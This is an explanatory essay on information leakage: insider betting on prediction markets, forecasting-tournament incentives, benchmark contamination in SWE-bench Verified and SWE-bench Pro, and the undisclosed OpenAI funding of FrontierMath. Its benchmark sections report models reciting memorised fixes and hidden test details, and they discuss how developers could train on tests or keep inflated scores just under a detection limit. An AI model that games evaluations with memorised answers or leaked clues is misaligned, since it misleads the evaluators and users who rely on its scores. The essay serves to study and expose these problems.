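A person who bets on a secret reveals something about it, even if they don't mean to. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI lab releases a new model by Friday, and it trades at 20 cents, which means traders put the chance at about one in five. An engineer at the lab knows the release is on Thursday. Other traders are offering 1,000 contracts at each of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 cents. The engineer buys all 5,000 for $2,000 and expects to collect $5,000. Anyone who looks at the market now sees a last price of 60 cents.

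Other traders can work out more than that from the bet. Suppose one of them thinks a new account is twelve times as likely to spend $2,000 like this if a release is coming as if it isn't. Before the bet, the odds of a release were 1 to 4. Multiplying by twelve makes them 3 to 1, so this trader is now 75% sure of a release, even though the engineer has told nobody about it. The trader should buy at any price below 75 cents, and doing so will push the price up towards 75.

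The engineer, like Hirshleifer's corn speculator, would prefer this to happen only after the buying is done. One way to stay unnoticed is to buy just the first 1,000 contracts, which cost $200 and bring a profit of $800. Another is to spread the purchases over several wallets. A careful insider can therefore profit while revealing very little through the price, and greedy or clumsy insiders reveal the most. The information may also come late. The thirteen browser wallets were so new that their bets could have given the public at most 40 hours' notice before the product appeared.

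### The case for letting insiders trade

The economist Robin Hanson gave the general argument for paying informed people through a market in *Patronizing Basic Research, Finding Consensus* (1993). He was looking for a better way to fund science, and proposed what he called an information prize. For example, a patron who wants to know how far the sea will rise under various levels of emissions subsidises an automatic broker that trades claims on the possible answers. People with information the current price doesn't reflect can profit by trading with the broker, and their trades move the price towards what they believe. The patron doesn't need to know in advance who the experts are or which methods will work, or to decide afterwards who contributed what.

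Hanson's reasoning about research can also apply to an engineer who knows a launch date. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, made a similar point when he told Axios in 2025 that Polymarket "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". When 60 Minutes asked about insiders, he said it was good for people to have an edge.

The value of insider betting depends on the fact it reveals. A launch date is foreknowledge in Hirshleifer's sense, and early news of it helps few people to do anything useful. The argument for insider betting is much stronger for facts that would otherwise stay hidden, such as a lab's private doubts about the safety of a product. Unfortunately, a market can pay out only on something that eventually becomes public. Hanson limited the information prize to questions that people expect to have a reasonably objective answer in the end. An employee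 can't profit on Polymarket from something the company will keep secret forever, because no contract on it would ever settle. An early price could do some good for facts between these two kinds, which will come out in a year or two.

Employers object that the information is theirs. The lab bears the cost if a rival learns the launch date, while the employee keeps the winnings, so the employee will sell the secret even when the leak does far more damage than the bet is worth. If a bet brings in $3,000 and the leak costs the lab $1 million, a lab that could bargain with the employee would happily pay $3,000 to prevent it. (It would then have to pay everyone else who knew the date, which is one reason companies use rules instead.)

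If AlphaRaccoon made $1.2 million, the traders on the other side of the bets lost $1.2 million, apart from fees. They chose to gamble, but their losses also affect the market's forecasts, for reasons that the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom modelled in 1985. In a simplified version, a dealer thinks an event has an even chance, and one customer in ten is an insider who knows the outcome. The others buy or sell at random. If the event is going to happen, 55 customers in 100 will buy: the 10 insiders and half of the other 90. If it isn't, only 45 will. A purchase therefore raises the dealer's estimate to 55%, and the dealer has to charge 55 cents to break even. Similarly, the dealer can pay sellers only 45 cents.

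If half the customers are insiders, the dealer has to sell at 75 cents and buy at 25. An outsider who estimates the chance at 65% after careful research then has no reason to buy, and the market loses that research. This may not matter for a launch date, since the insiders know the answer and the outsiders are guessing. It matters more for questions that nobody can answer yet, such as whether a ceasefire will last. A platform that becomes known for insider betting may lose the outsiders it needs to forecast those questions.

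Hanson's original scheme deals with both objections better than Polymarket does, because a willing patron covers the broker's losses. A lab could subsidise a market among its own staff on whether a model will ship on time. An employee who knew of a delay would profit by revealing it, and the lab would be paying for information about its own schedule. Polymarket's traders mostly pay each other, and many of them presumably don't realise that they are paying for the information.

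Bets that reveal military secrets are harder to defend under any scheme, because the disclosure itself does the harm. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes an analysis by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, which Reuters first reported. The group looked for wagers of at least $2,500 at odds of 35% or less, typically from new accounts that cashed out and disappeared. It found 152 such wallets that had bet on military events, with an average win rate of 97.2% and total winnings of $8 million. Chance can't explain that rate if the group chose the wallets without regard to whether they won, but the rate proves much less if winning and cashing out helped a wallet get onto the list.

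Hours before the United States began bombing Iran, one of these wallets bet on American military action, and two other traders copied it with bets of $200,000 and $100,000. If traders can spot such a bet in time to copy it, a foreign intelligence service can too.

Van Dyke's defence runs into the same problem. Prosecutors say that he helped to plan the raid on Maduro, signed a nondisclosure agreement as late as 8 December 2025, opened a Polymarket account on 26 December and spent $33,934 on bets that paid more than $400,000 after the raid on 3 January. His lawyer says that he did nothing wrong by his own lights, because he never disclosed details of the operation. The judge has barred the defence from telling jurors that keeping the agreement is an answer to insider trading, Inquisitr reports. (His lawyers have also suggested that public information could explain the bets.)

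Whatever the jury decides about Van Dyke, Coplan's argument can't justify a bet like that. If the bet moves the price, it warns the enemy, and if it doesn't, the public learns nothing and the bettor has only taken other people's money.

### What employers now forbid

Polymarket and Kalshi have both become stricter about insider trading. Kalshi banned two people over alleged insider trading in February 2026, one of them a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast. Polymarket tightened its monitoring within a week of the charges against Van Dyke, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* (2026). In June, Sidley noted that a leading platform would start asking some users to verify their employer before trading in the riskier markets.

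Employers were slower to respond. When Semafor asked more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and hedge funds in March 2026, few had explicit rules on prediction markets. OpenAI was an exception, having updated its policy shortly before it dismissed the employee. Other employers adopted rules in the spring, and Apple did so in November.

Some of these rules depend on what the employee knew. Intelligize reports that OpenAI and United Airlines bar only trades in which inside knowledge gives an unfair advantage, and that the construction and engineering firm Emcor prohibits trades tied to nonpublic information. Others depend only on what the bet is about. The hard drive maker Seagate forbids "speculative activities where Seagate is the subject", and the gunmaker Smith & Wesson bars any prediction market position connected to the company.

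A ban on bets about certain subjects is much easier to enforce. The employer needs to show only that the employee made the bet, whereas a rule about inside knowledge leads to arguments about rumours and lucky guesses. An engineer who has heard three conflicting launch dates in the canteen may not be sure whether they count. The ban is a small restriction on honest employees, since few people need to bet on their own employer. But a chip supplier's staff may know when an AI lab plans to launch, and a ban on bets about the supplier wouldn't stop them from betting on the date. For labs, the best rule is probably a ban on all bets about the company, its products and its close rivals, plus a rule against using confidential information for any other bet. Labs should ask the same of contractors and anyone they brief early.

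The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine recommends that staff in sensitive roles disclose their prediction-market accounts. That would help with honest or forgetful people, but someone who opens thirteen wallets for one bet won't disclose them.

The threat of dismissal is enough to deter small bets but not large ones. Suppose that losing a job at an AI lab costs an employee $300,000 in pay and career prospects. The four accounts that bet on GPT-5.2 made about $3,250 each on average, so a risk of discovery just above 1% would make the expected loss greater than the gain. An employee who gained $1.2 million would still profit even if discovery were certain, so employers depend on prosecutors, or on platforms that limit the size of bets, to deter insiders in such cases.

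### Prizes for rank

Forecasting tournaments don't have most of these problems. Entrants submit probabilities for future events and are scored on accuracy, usually without staking their own money. But prizes for the highest-ranked entrants create a different reason for secrecy. Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen discussed three forecasting websites, Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021). They argued that tournaments on Metaculus discouraged people from sharing information and encouraged them to misstate their real probabilities, because only the top few places earned money.

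A small example shows both effects. Ten people forecast one event, and $1,000 goes to whoever comes closest, with ties splitting the prize. All ten say 60%, then one finds a document that justifies 90%. If she keeps it to herself and says 90%, she wins whenever the event happens, so her expected prize is $900. If she posts the document, everyone moves to 90%, and her expected prize falls to $100. If the organisers had instead paid each entrant only for their own accuracy, posting the document would have cost her nothing.

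Suppose that all ten have read the document and believe 90%. An entrant who says 90% like the rest can expect $100. One who says 99% while the others say 90% wins the whole prize if the event happens, and so can expect $900. The tournament therefore also rewards people for overstating their confidence. Exaggeration is riskier with more questions, because a few confident mistakes can ruin a total score, but anyone who needs to overtake the leaders still has some incentive to exaggerate.

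A trader would want to publish the document as soon as they had finished buying. A tournament leader would want to wait until the questions close, because rivals can revise their forecasts until then. By that time, the reasoning may be useless to anyone who had a decision to make, which is bad for a sponsor who wanted to understand the question as well as get a number.

Sempere and Lawsen's remedies address different parts of the problem. To discourage exaggeration, organisers can award the prize by lottery, giving entrants with better scores a better chance of winning, or rank people over many questions rather than a few. If each entrant's chance rises in direct proportion to a well-designed accuracy score, entrants do best by reporting what they believe. But the lottery does not encourage them to share information, because there is still only one prize and anything that improves a rival's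 score reduces their own chance of winning.

Scoring people in groups does more to discourage them from hoarding information. If a team's reward depends on the accuracy of its joint forecast, a member who finds a useful document gains by showing it to the others. But in a team of ten, the member who finds it gets only a tenth of the reward, and teams competing for one prize will keep secrets from each other. A scoring rule could instead credit each person for how much their information improved everyone's forecast, though the credit is hard to divide when several people found overlapping evidence.

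Sempere and Lawsen also suggest separating the people who gather information from the people who forecast. The forecasters say which evidence changed their minds, and the gatherers earn rewards on that basis. Forecasters who aren't competing for those rewards have little reason to deny anyone credit, and gatherers earn nothing from a document until they show it to somebody.

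## SWE-bench Verified and the leak of public tests into training

AI labs also compete for rank, mostly through benchmark scores, and the answers to many benchmarks are on the internet. A model exposed to test questions or answers before or during the test can score well without being able to solve the problems. Researchers call this exposure *contamination*. One of the best-documented cases is SWE-bench Verified, which for about eighteen months was a standard test of how well AI models write software.

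### How old bug fixes became an answer key

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original test, SWE-bench, from the records of 12 popular open-source Python projects. Contributors to these projects discuss bugs publicly on GitHub, and anyone can submit a fix. The researchers collected about 90,000 submissions and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported problem and that changed the project's automated tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept only fixes that made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. A model receives the problem report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests. It succeeds if the tests pass.

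Every task therefore had a published solution, which did no harm for years. Open-source projects publish fixes so that people can use them, and programmers saved time by copying them. Training models on the fixes was also sensible, since they are good examples of how to repair code. They became an answer key only when people started ranking models on whether they could write the same fixes unaided, and by then nobody could withdraw the copies.

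Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of leakage by comparing scores on bugs fixed before 2023 with scores on later ones. They found little difference for most models and concluded that models were unlikely to "cheat" by reproducing newer code. But the best model, Claude 2, solved under 2% of the tasks, and under 5% even when it received the files that needed editing, so there were few successes that memorization could have explained.

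The test became more important after OpenAI cleaned it up. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the tasks for vague instructions and unfair tests. Three people checked each task, and one serious objection was enough to remove it. They rejected 68.3%, and OpenAI released 500 of the rest in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, describes how the scores then regularly appeared in launch announcements, sales presentations and executive briefings. OpenAI also used the test to help judge the risk from its models' growing ability to act on their own, so a contaminated score could make a model look more dangerous as well as more useful.

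OpenAI warned at the launch that models trained on internet text had probably already been exposed to these tasks. The warning seems to have had little effect. Once every major lab was reporting the score, a lab that left it out would have looked as if it had done badly.

### What OpenAI found in 2026

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, and it advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tasks that models still failed were faulty, and models had seen some of the answers. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

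OpenAI looked for faults in the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. One set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, so a good solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three because the original programmer had fixed all three at once. A further 5.1% had other problems.

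The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because o3 was more likely to struggle with faulty tasks than with sound ones. It represents 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved the rest would score 83.6%, so models at 80.9% had very little room to improve honestly.

These faults also make memory more useful. A model can't reliably work out the name `get_annotation` by reasoning, but it may produce the name if it trained on the original fix. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models, for example when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the instructions did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the web-development project the task came from, had added such a setting around version 4.1.

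OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the fix and the tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. Another model judged how much each reply added to what GPT-5 had already revealed, and staff reviewed the strongest examples. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem report, for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, from only the task's identification number.

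This is convincing evidence of exposure, but OpenAI gave examples rather than a count, and a recited fix doesn't show how much exposure raised a model's score. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring that. They disguised each project without changing what it did, by renaming files and functions, reordering the code, rewriting the part near the bug and rewording the problem report. `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Four models' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points.

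Disguised code might be harder to work with, so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on tasks created after the models' release. Success rates held up on those tasks, although the models needed more steps. Most of the drop on the old tasks therefore probably comes from lost familiarity, though some of that may be familiarity with the projects rather than with the test. Familiarity with a project such as Django is useful, and renaming everything removes that too.

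The same problem affects another of their findings, that each model recalled something specific about more than 65% of the tasks. Naming the right file counted as recall, and a model with good knowledge of the project might guess the file. Each model also recalled parts of the fix or the tests for more than 18% of the tasks, which is stronger evidence.

### The replacement

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks but also draws them from the history of existing projects. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the next day, described an audit of 100 of the benchmark's tasks and included a plea not to switch. Many of the tests barely checked the feature the task asked for. One set of tests would fail a correct solution because the project contained a bug when the benchmark's makers copied it.

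By July, OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final call, put the figure at 27.4%, and a review by human engineers put it at 34.1%. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models had copied existing solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

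The 80.3% looks suspicious next to OpenAI's own audit. In the agents' review, 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks had tests that were too easy to pass. About another 23% were broken in other ways, mostly because their tests were too strict or their instructions were vague or misleading. A model that failed all of that 23% and passed everything else would score about 77%. The best models must have passed some tasks that an honest solver would usually fail, either by guessing well or because they had seen the fixes.

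OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tests from scratch. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) does this with 100 new change requests for existing open-source projects. Only 24 are public, and the other 76 form a *holdout set*, test questions kept from model developers so that scores on them can be trusted. This works only if the owner keeps them private.

### How answers reach a model

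*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez et al., 2024) lists ten forms of contamination, most of which can happen by accident. Labs collect terabytes of training text from the web, far too much for anyone to read, and test questions get in with the rest. They also get in when users paste them into a chatbot whose developer later trains on the conversations. If a lab trains a model on the output of another that has learned the answers, the new model may learn them too, even if nobody at that lab ever handled the test.

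Labs usually screen their training text by searching for passages that match the test. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for 50 matching characters in a row. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed that paraphrases easily get past this sort of check. They trained a small model, Llama 2 13B, on reworded test questions. Its score on GSM8k, a test of grade-school maths, rose from 28.7% to 95.3%, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 54.8% to 85.9%.

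That experiment was extreme because the model trained on the reworded MMLU questions 16 times. But ordinary training data contains paraphrases too. Yang and colleagues found reworded questions from HumanEval, a coding test, in a training set that GPT-3.5 had generated. Leech and colleagues also cite a version of Google's Gemini whose HumanEval score rose from 74.4% to 89.0% after just one exposure to the test.

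A lab could also train on the test deliberately. Leech and colleagues point out that a scientist would refuse, because the score would no longer measure anything, but a business that mainly wants attention might do it. Outsiders would struggle to prove it was deliberate, because the result would look the same if the lab had trained on the test by accident.

A lab can end up training on a test without deliberately adding it to the training data, by choosing not to look very hard for it. Suppose that a thorough search for paraphrases would take a lab a month and lower its next score by four points, and that its rivals don't bother. The careful lab would drop down the ranking, and customers couldn't see why, so a lab that wants to keep its place has a reason not to search thoroughly.

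If a model can search the web, it may also come across published answers while taking the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this to varying degrees in all six medical benchmarks they examined in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, and estimated that it could inflate scores by up to 4%. Cleaning the training data doesn't prevent this, so the evaluator has to control what the model can access. The research group Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without network access and removes each project's later history, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now also carries the label "Flawed".

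### Forecasting questions that give away their answers

Tests of forecasting can also leak answers, even to a model whose training data is clean. The best way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait, but that can take years. Researchers often ask about past events instead, and try to limit the model to what people knew beforehand. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show that the choice of questions can reveal the answers.

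One example is a question that someone might have asked in 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" A researcher can use it as a test in 2025 because the answer is already known to be no. If the answer were yes, nobody could grade the question until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A model that knows it is taking a graded test in 2025 can therefore work out that the answer is no.

The same reasoning applies to questions about whether something will happen "before 2036". If researchers can already grade such a question, the answer must be yes, because a no can't be confirmed until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way. In another, at least 10% were trivial to answer given when they had resolved. Suppose a forecaster's average error is 0.20 on ordinary questions and zero on the 10% whose answers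 can be deduced this way. Its overall average error falls to 0.18, which could put it ahead of a better forecaster that doesn't use this clue.

A question's wording can also give away its answer, especially when researchers write the questions from old news reports. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would ask that unless it had happened, or unless they had altered a question about something that had. Even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that dataset.

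Search engines make the problem worse. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology still appeared prominently, though it became world-famous only during the pandemic.

Question writers can fix much of this. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if the researcher could by now have confirmed every possible answer. Under that rule, the question about the Queen could not have been used until 2026. They argue that the scores are hard to trust as long as a model could have exploited these leaks, but they don't claim to have shown that any model did.

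### Marker strings and fresh questions

A simple defence against contamination is a marker string, also called a canary string. A test's author puts a long random string of characters in every file and asks developers to delete any document containing it from their training data. Anyone can later check a model by giving it the first half of the string and asking for the rest. The string is too long to guess, so a model that completes it must have been trained on text that contained it.

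A model that completes a marker string may have learned it from an article about such strings rather than from the test. Failure to complete it proves even less, because people can repeat the questions without the marker, in a forum post or a paraphrase. Leech and colleagues recommend that test authors all reuse one existing string, so that developers can filter out every marked test with a single search. But completing a shared string doesn't show which test leaked. The idea came too late for SWE-bench, because the fixes were already in the projects' own records, unmarked, before the test existed.

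Another approach is to write new questions as hard as the old ones and see whether the model does worse on them. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k.

1. They showed human writers three old problems at a time and asked for new ones that took the same number of steps to solve.
2. Other people solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers threw out any problem where the two answers differed.
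3. They selected 1,205 problems so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k.
4. They checked that the two sets were alike. People who tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.
5. They gave both sets to the models and compared the scores.

The worst models scored about 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed hardly any drop. A small drop doesn't rule out memorisation, though, because a strong model may have memorised the old problems and still be able to solve the new ones.

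A large drop doesn't prove exposure either. A developer may have trained on very similar problems, or tried several versions of a model and released the one that scored best on the test. Zhang and colleagues found that one of the models with the largest drops showed little sign of recognising the old questions. New questions also take a lot of work to write, and they don't stay unseen. To test commercial models, the researchers had to send the new problems to the companies that own the models, so they held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked.

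### A worked example of CapBencher

*CapBencher* is a method for designing tests that can reveal when their answers have leaked into training. For each question, the test's author prepares several equally correct answers, picks one at random and publishes only that one. Even a model that can solve every question can only guess which answer the author picked, so there is a limit to how well it should score unless it has trained on the published answers.

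For example, the author could turn "What is 17 × 3?" into "Work out 17 × 3, then add either 1 or 2." Both 52 and 53 are correct. The author tosses a coin to choose between them and publishes 53. A model that can multiply will match the published answer half the time, or every time if it has memorised that answer.

Suppose a test has 400 questions like this. A model that gets all the arithmetic right should match about 200 answers, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{400 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 10$. It would match 230 or more, a score of at least 57.5%, only about once in 600 attempts. A score that high is strong evidence that the model has seen the key. The test can still rank models that haven't seen the key, because one that gets 90% of the arithmetic right should score 45% and one that gets 60% right should score 30%.

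The alarm is less sensitive for weaker models. Let $a$ be the share of questions the model can really solve, and $m$ the share of the published answers it has memorised, spread evenly over the test. Its expected score is

$$m + (1 - m)\,\frac{a}{2}.$$

| Share it can really solve | Honest score | Score with 20% of the key memorised | Share memorised to reach 57.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 60% | 15% |
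| 90% | 45% | 56% | 23% |
| 60% | 30% | 44% | 39% |

The model in the bottom row gains 14 points by memorising a fifth of the key, and its score stays well below the limit. A developer could therefore cheat and keep its score just below the limit.

CapBencher also detects only exposure to the published key. If a model has learned from some other website that 17 × 3 is 51, it still has to guess between 52 and 53, so CapBencher does not flag it. The coin tosses also make close comparisons harder. A two-point gap between strong models shrinks to one point, while luck typically moves each score by more than two points. The author has to randomize the answers before publishing them.

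SWE-bench Verified had something like this alarm by accident. A test that accepts only the name `get_annotation`, when other names would work just as well, limits how high a model can honestly score. That is why GPT-5.2 solving 31 nearly impossible tasks was such a useful clue.

### Why only the developer can check

Outsiders can check only indirectly whether a test was in a leading lab's training data, because the leading labs don't publish that data for others to search. Leech and colleagues mention privacy, competition and copyright lawsuits as reasons. Outsiders can ask a model to complete a test question, but Yang and colleagues note that a model may complete it without having trained on it, and that a model trained on a paraphrase may fail to complete it.

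Llemma's developers published the training data for this family of maths models and reported finding a very small number of GSM8k problems in it. The models then scored almost as well on Zhang and colleagues' fresh questions, which suggests that the leak did little harm. Nobody outside the company can combine these two kinds of evidence for most commercial models, because the training data isn't public.

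We can therefore infer less from a lab's silence about contamination than from a seller's silence about Grossman's box of apples. A lab that let outsiders search its training data might be sued or lose an advantage over rivals. It may also not know whether the data is contaminated, because paraphrases are hard to find even with all the data.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added an asterisk to the SWE-bench Pro score and noted that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic put a similar footnote in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra complains that both kept reporting the scores. Such a footnote does a lab little harm when every competitor has the same problem, and customers can't tell from it how many points to take off.

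OpenAI could easily have told people more about the faulty tasks. In 2024 it released its reviewers' verdicts on every SWE-bench task they had checked, but according to Ganhotra, it published no task-by-task verdicts for either of its 2026 audits. With those verdicts, anyone who had a model's results for each task could have recalculated the model's score on the sound tasks.

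## FrontierMath and the undisclosed funder

Keeping a test's questions off the internet is one way to stop models from training on them. In 2024 the nonprofit Epoch AI hired more than 60 mathematicians to write new problems for a benchmark called FrontierMath. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, but each has a definite answer that a computer can check. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from January 2025, the mathematicians signed nondisclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or type them into online editors.

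Epoch announced the benchmark on 7 November 2024, when leading models could solve less than 2% of it. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had solved just over 25%. About seven hours before that, Epoch had posted a new version of the FrontierMath paper, thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". This fifth version was the first to mention OpenAI, but it didn't mention money or access. Many of the mathematicians apparently still knew nothing about either a month later, when one of Epoch's contractors wrote the LessWrong post.

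### What OpenAI owned and could see

Epoch then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had the statements and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch was still finalising and for which OpenAI would get only the statements. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

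Those 50 problems were meant to be the holdout set, so it was unfinished when o3 scored 25%. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, at first wrote as if it were finished. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said on Reddit that Epoch was still developing the set and had not yet verified OpenAI's score. OpenAI had run the test itself, using its own copy of the problems and answers.

Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Readers on LessWrong urged Epoch to get this in writing, and one offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. A mathematician who had contributed problems doubted that a written promise would be very reassuring, since it wasn't clear how anyone would check it, and people often train on data without noticing. A written promise would at least have made a breach riskier for OpenAI, especially if an employee reported it.

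OpenAI's Nat McAleese replied publicly that the company "did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3". This denial is broader than a promise not to train on the problems, because it also rules out using them to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI had not answered a question about training that Meyer (2025) asked for the article *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. The headline quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, who said people should not take OpenAI seriously unless it explained how it had used its access.

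### What Epoch told the mathematicians

The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that most of the contributors believed their work would stay private and that only Epoch would use it. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the problems. But Epoch conceded in a later clarification that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. It did tell some of the mathematicians, though not systematically.

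Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to name it publicly before the November launch, but got that permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder and made openness with the mathematicians a condition of the deal. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly.

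### Why the sponsor mattered

Few people had reason to care who paid for FrontierMath while every model was failing it. Then one model scored more than ten times as high as the others, and its developer turned out to have funded the test and to own the problems. The sponsor's name was now what lawyers call a material fact, one that could change a reasonable person's decision. An investor would want to know it before relying on the score, just as a doctor would want to know that a drug's manufacturer had paid for the trial.

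OpenAI had something to gain from silence, because a record on a neutral organisation's test is more impressive than a record on one's own. Ars Technica had reported in November that the problems were kept unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them. Epoch needed mathematicians as well as money. Some mathematicians would probably have refused to work for an AI lab, and others might have asked for more than the $300 to $1,000 per problem offered in a job advert. The LessWrong post points out that people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit.

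None of this shows that anyone at Epoch kept quiet for these reasons. The post's author suggested that the staff who recruited the mathematicians may not have been the staff who dealt with OpenAI. If OpenAI wanted silence to get better publicity, it probably miscalculated, because the story came out when many people were already looking at the score.

Grossman's buyers could tell that a silent seller was hiding a low count because they knew he had counted his apples. Readers of the FrontierMath paper didn't know there was a sponsor to ask about, so they took the lack of disclosure to mean that Epoch was independent. A contract therefore keeps a secret much better when it hides the deal's existence and not just its terms.

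### Did access raise the score?

OpenAI had an undisclosed interest in the test and undisclosed access to the answers. That doesn't show that the 25% was inflated, and nobody seems to have produced evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. Glazer thought the score was genuine, partly because he believed OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal tests. That reason is weak, because a record score is valuable. Another LessWrong user made the better argument that Epoch began collecting problems only around September 2024, which left OpenAI little time to use them in developing o3.

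A lab can also benefit from a test without training on it. If it can run the test whenever it likes, it can try a change on a small model and keep the change if the score rises. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* thought a private benchmark would be fine if Epoch applied it only to new releases, but that running it on demand would plausibly help OpenAI build better systems faster. McAleese's denial covers this use for o1 and o3, but not for later models.

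Epoch later ran its own test of o3 and got a different result from OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several innocent explanations. OpenAI may have given the model better supporting software or more computing time, and it may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. These differences make it hard to tell from the two scores whether access helped.

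The holdout set allows a fairer comparison. Glazer, whom Montti quotes in Search Engine Journal, said that Epoch would choose the holdout problems at random from a larger set, so they should be about as hard as the others. If access helps OpenAI's models, the models should do worse on problems whose solutions OpenAI lacks. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports GPT-5.4 Pro's results, including those on Tier 4, an extra set of especially hard problems that OpenAI also commissioned.

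| Problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither gap is statistically significant, and they are in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved eight Tier 4 problems, including five of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. If access made no difference, we would expect three or four of the eight to be among those 20.

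This is reassuring, but 53 problems is a small sample. Luck alone would typically produce a gap of seven or eight points between groups of these sizes, so the 10-point gap in the top row could reflect no advantage or an advantage of 20 points. That gap is also for a model that OpenAI released more than a year after o3.

### What secrecy costs

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content (the questions, answers and scoring rules) private and making its design (what the test is supposed to measure, and the evidence that it does) public. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, works roughly like this. Its owner keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades.

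Private questions protect a test from contamination, although the company that runs a commercial model still receives every question that evaluators send it. But outsiders can't repeat a private test or study the wrong answers, so they have to trust whoever runs it. Truong and colleagues think it is easier to trust the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests face recognition software on images that it keeps from the vendors and has no commercial stake in the results. Scale AI also runs private tests, but it supplies AI developers with training data that may resemble the test questions. Secrecy can also make an evaluation less accurate. Truong and colleagues cite theoretical work on a "price of opacity", which arises when evaluators don't know what the people they are evaluating believe about the hidden rules.

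FrontierMath came fairly close to this ideal, since its questions were kept from the public and Epoch had published a paper on how it made them. But OpenAI could read the questions. When a public test leaks into training data, every lab has about the same chance to benefit, whereas only OpenAI could benefit from reading FrontierMath. Truong and colleagues say the public should know who defines a benchmark, but the public also needs to know who can read it.

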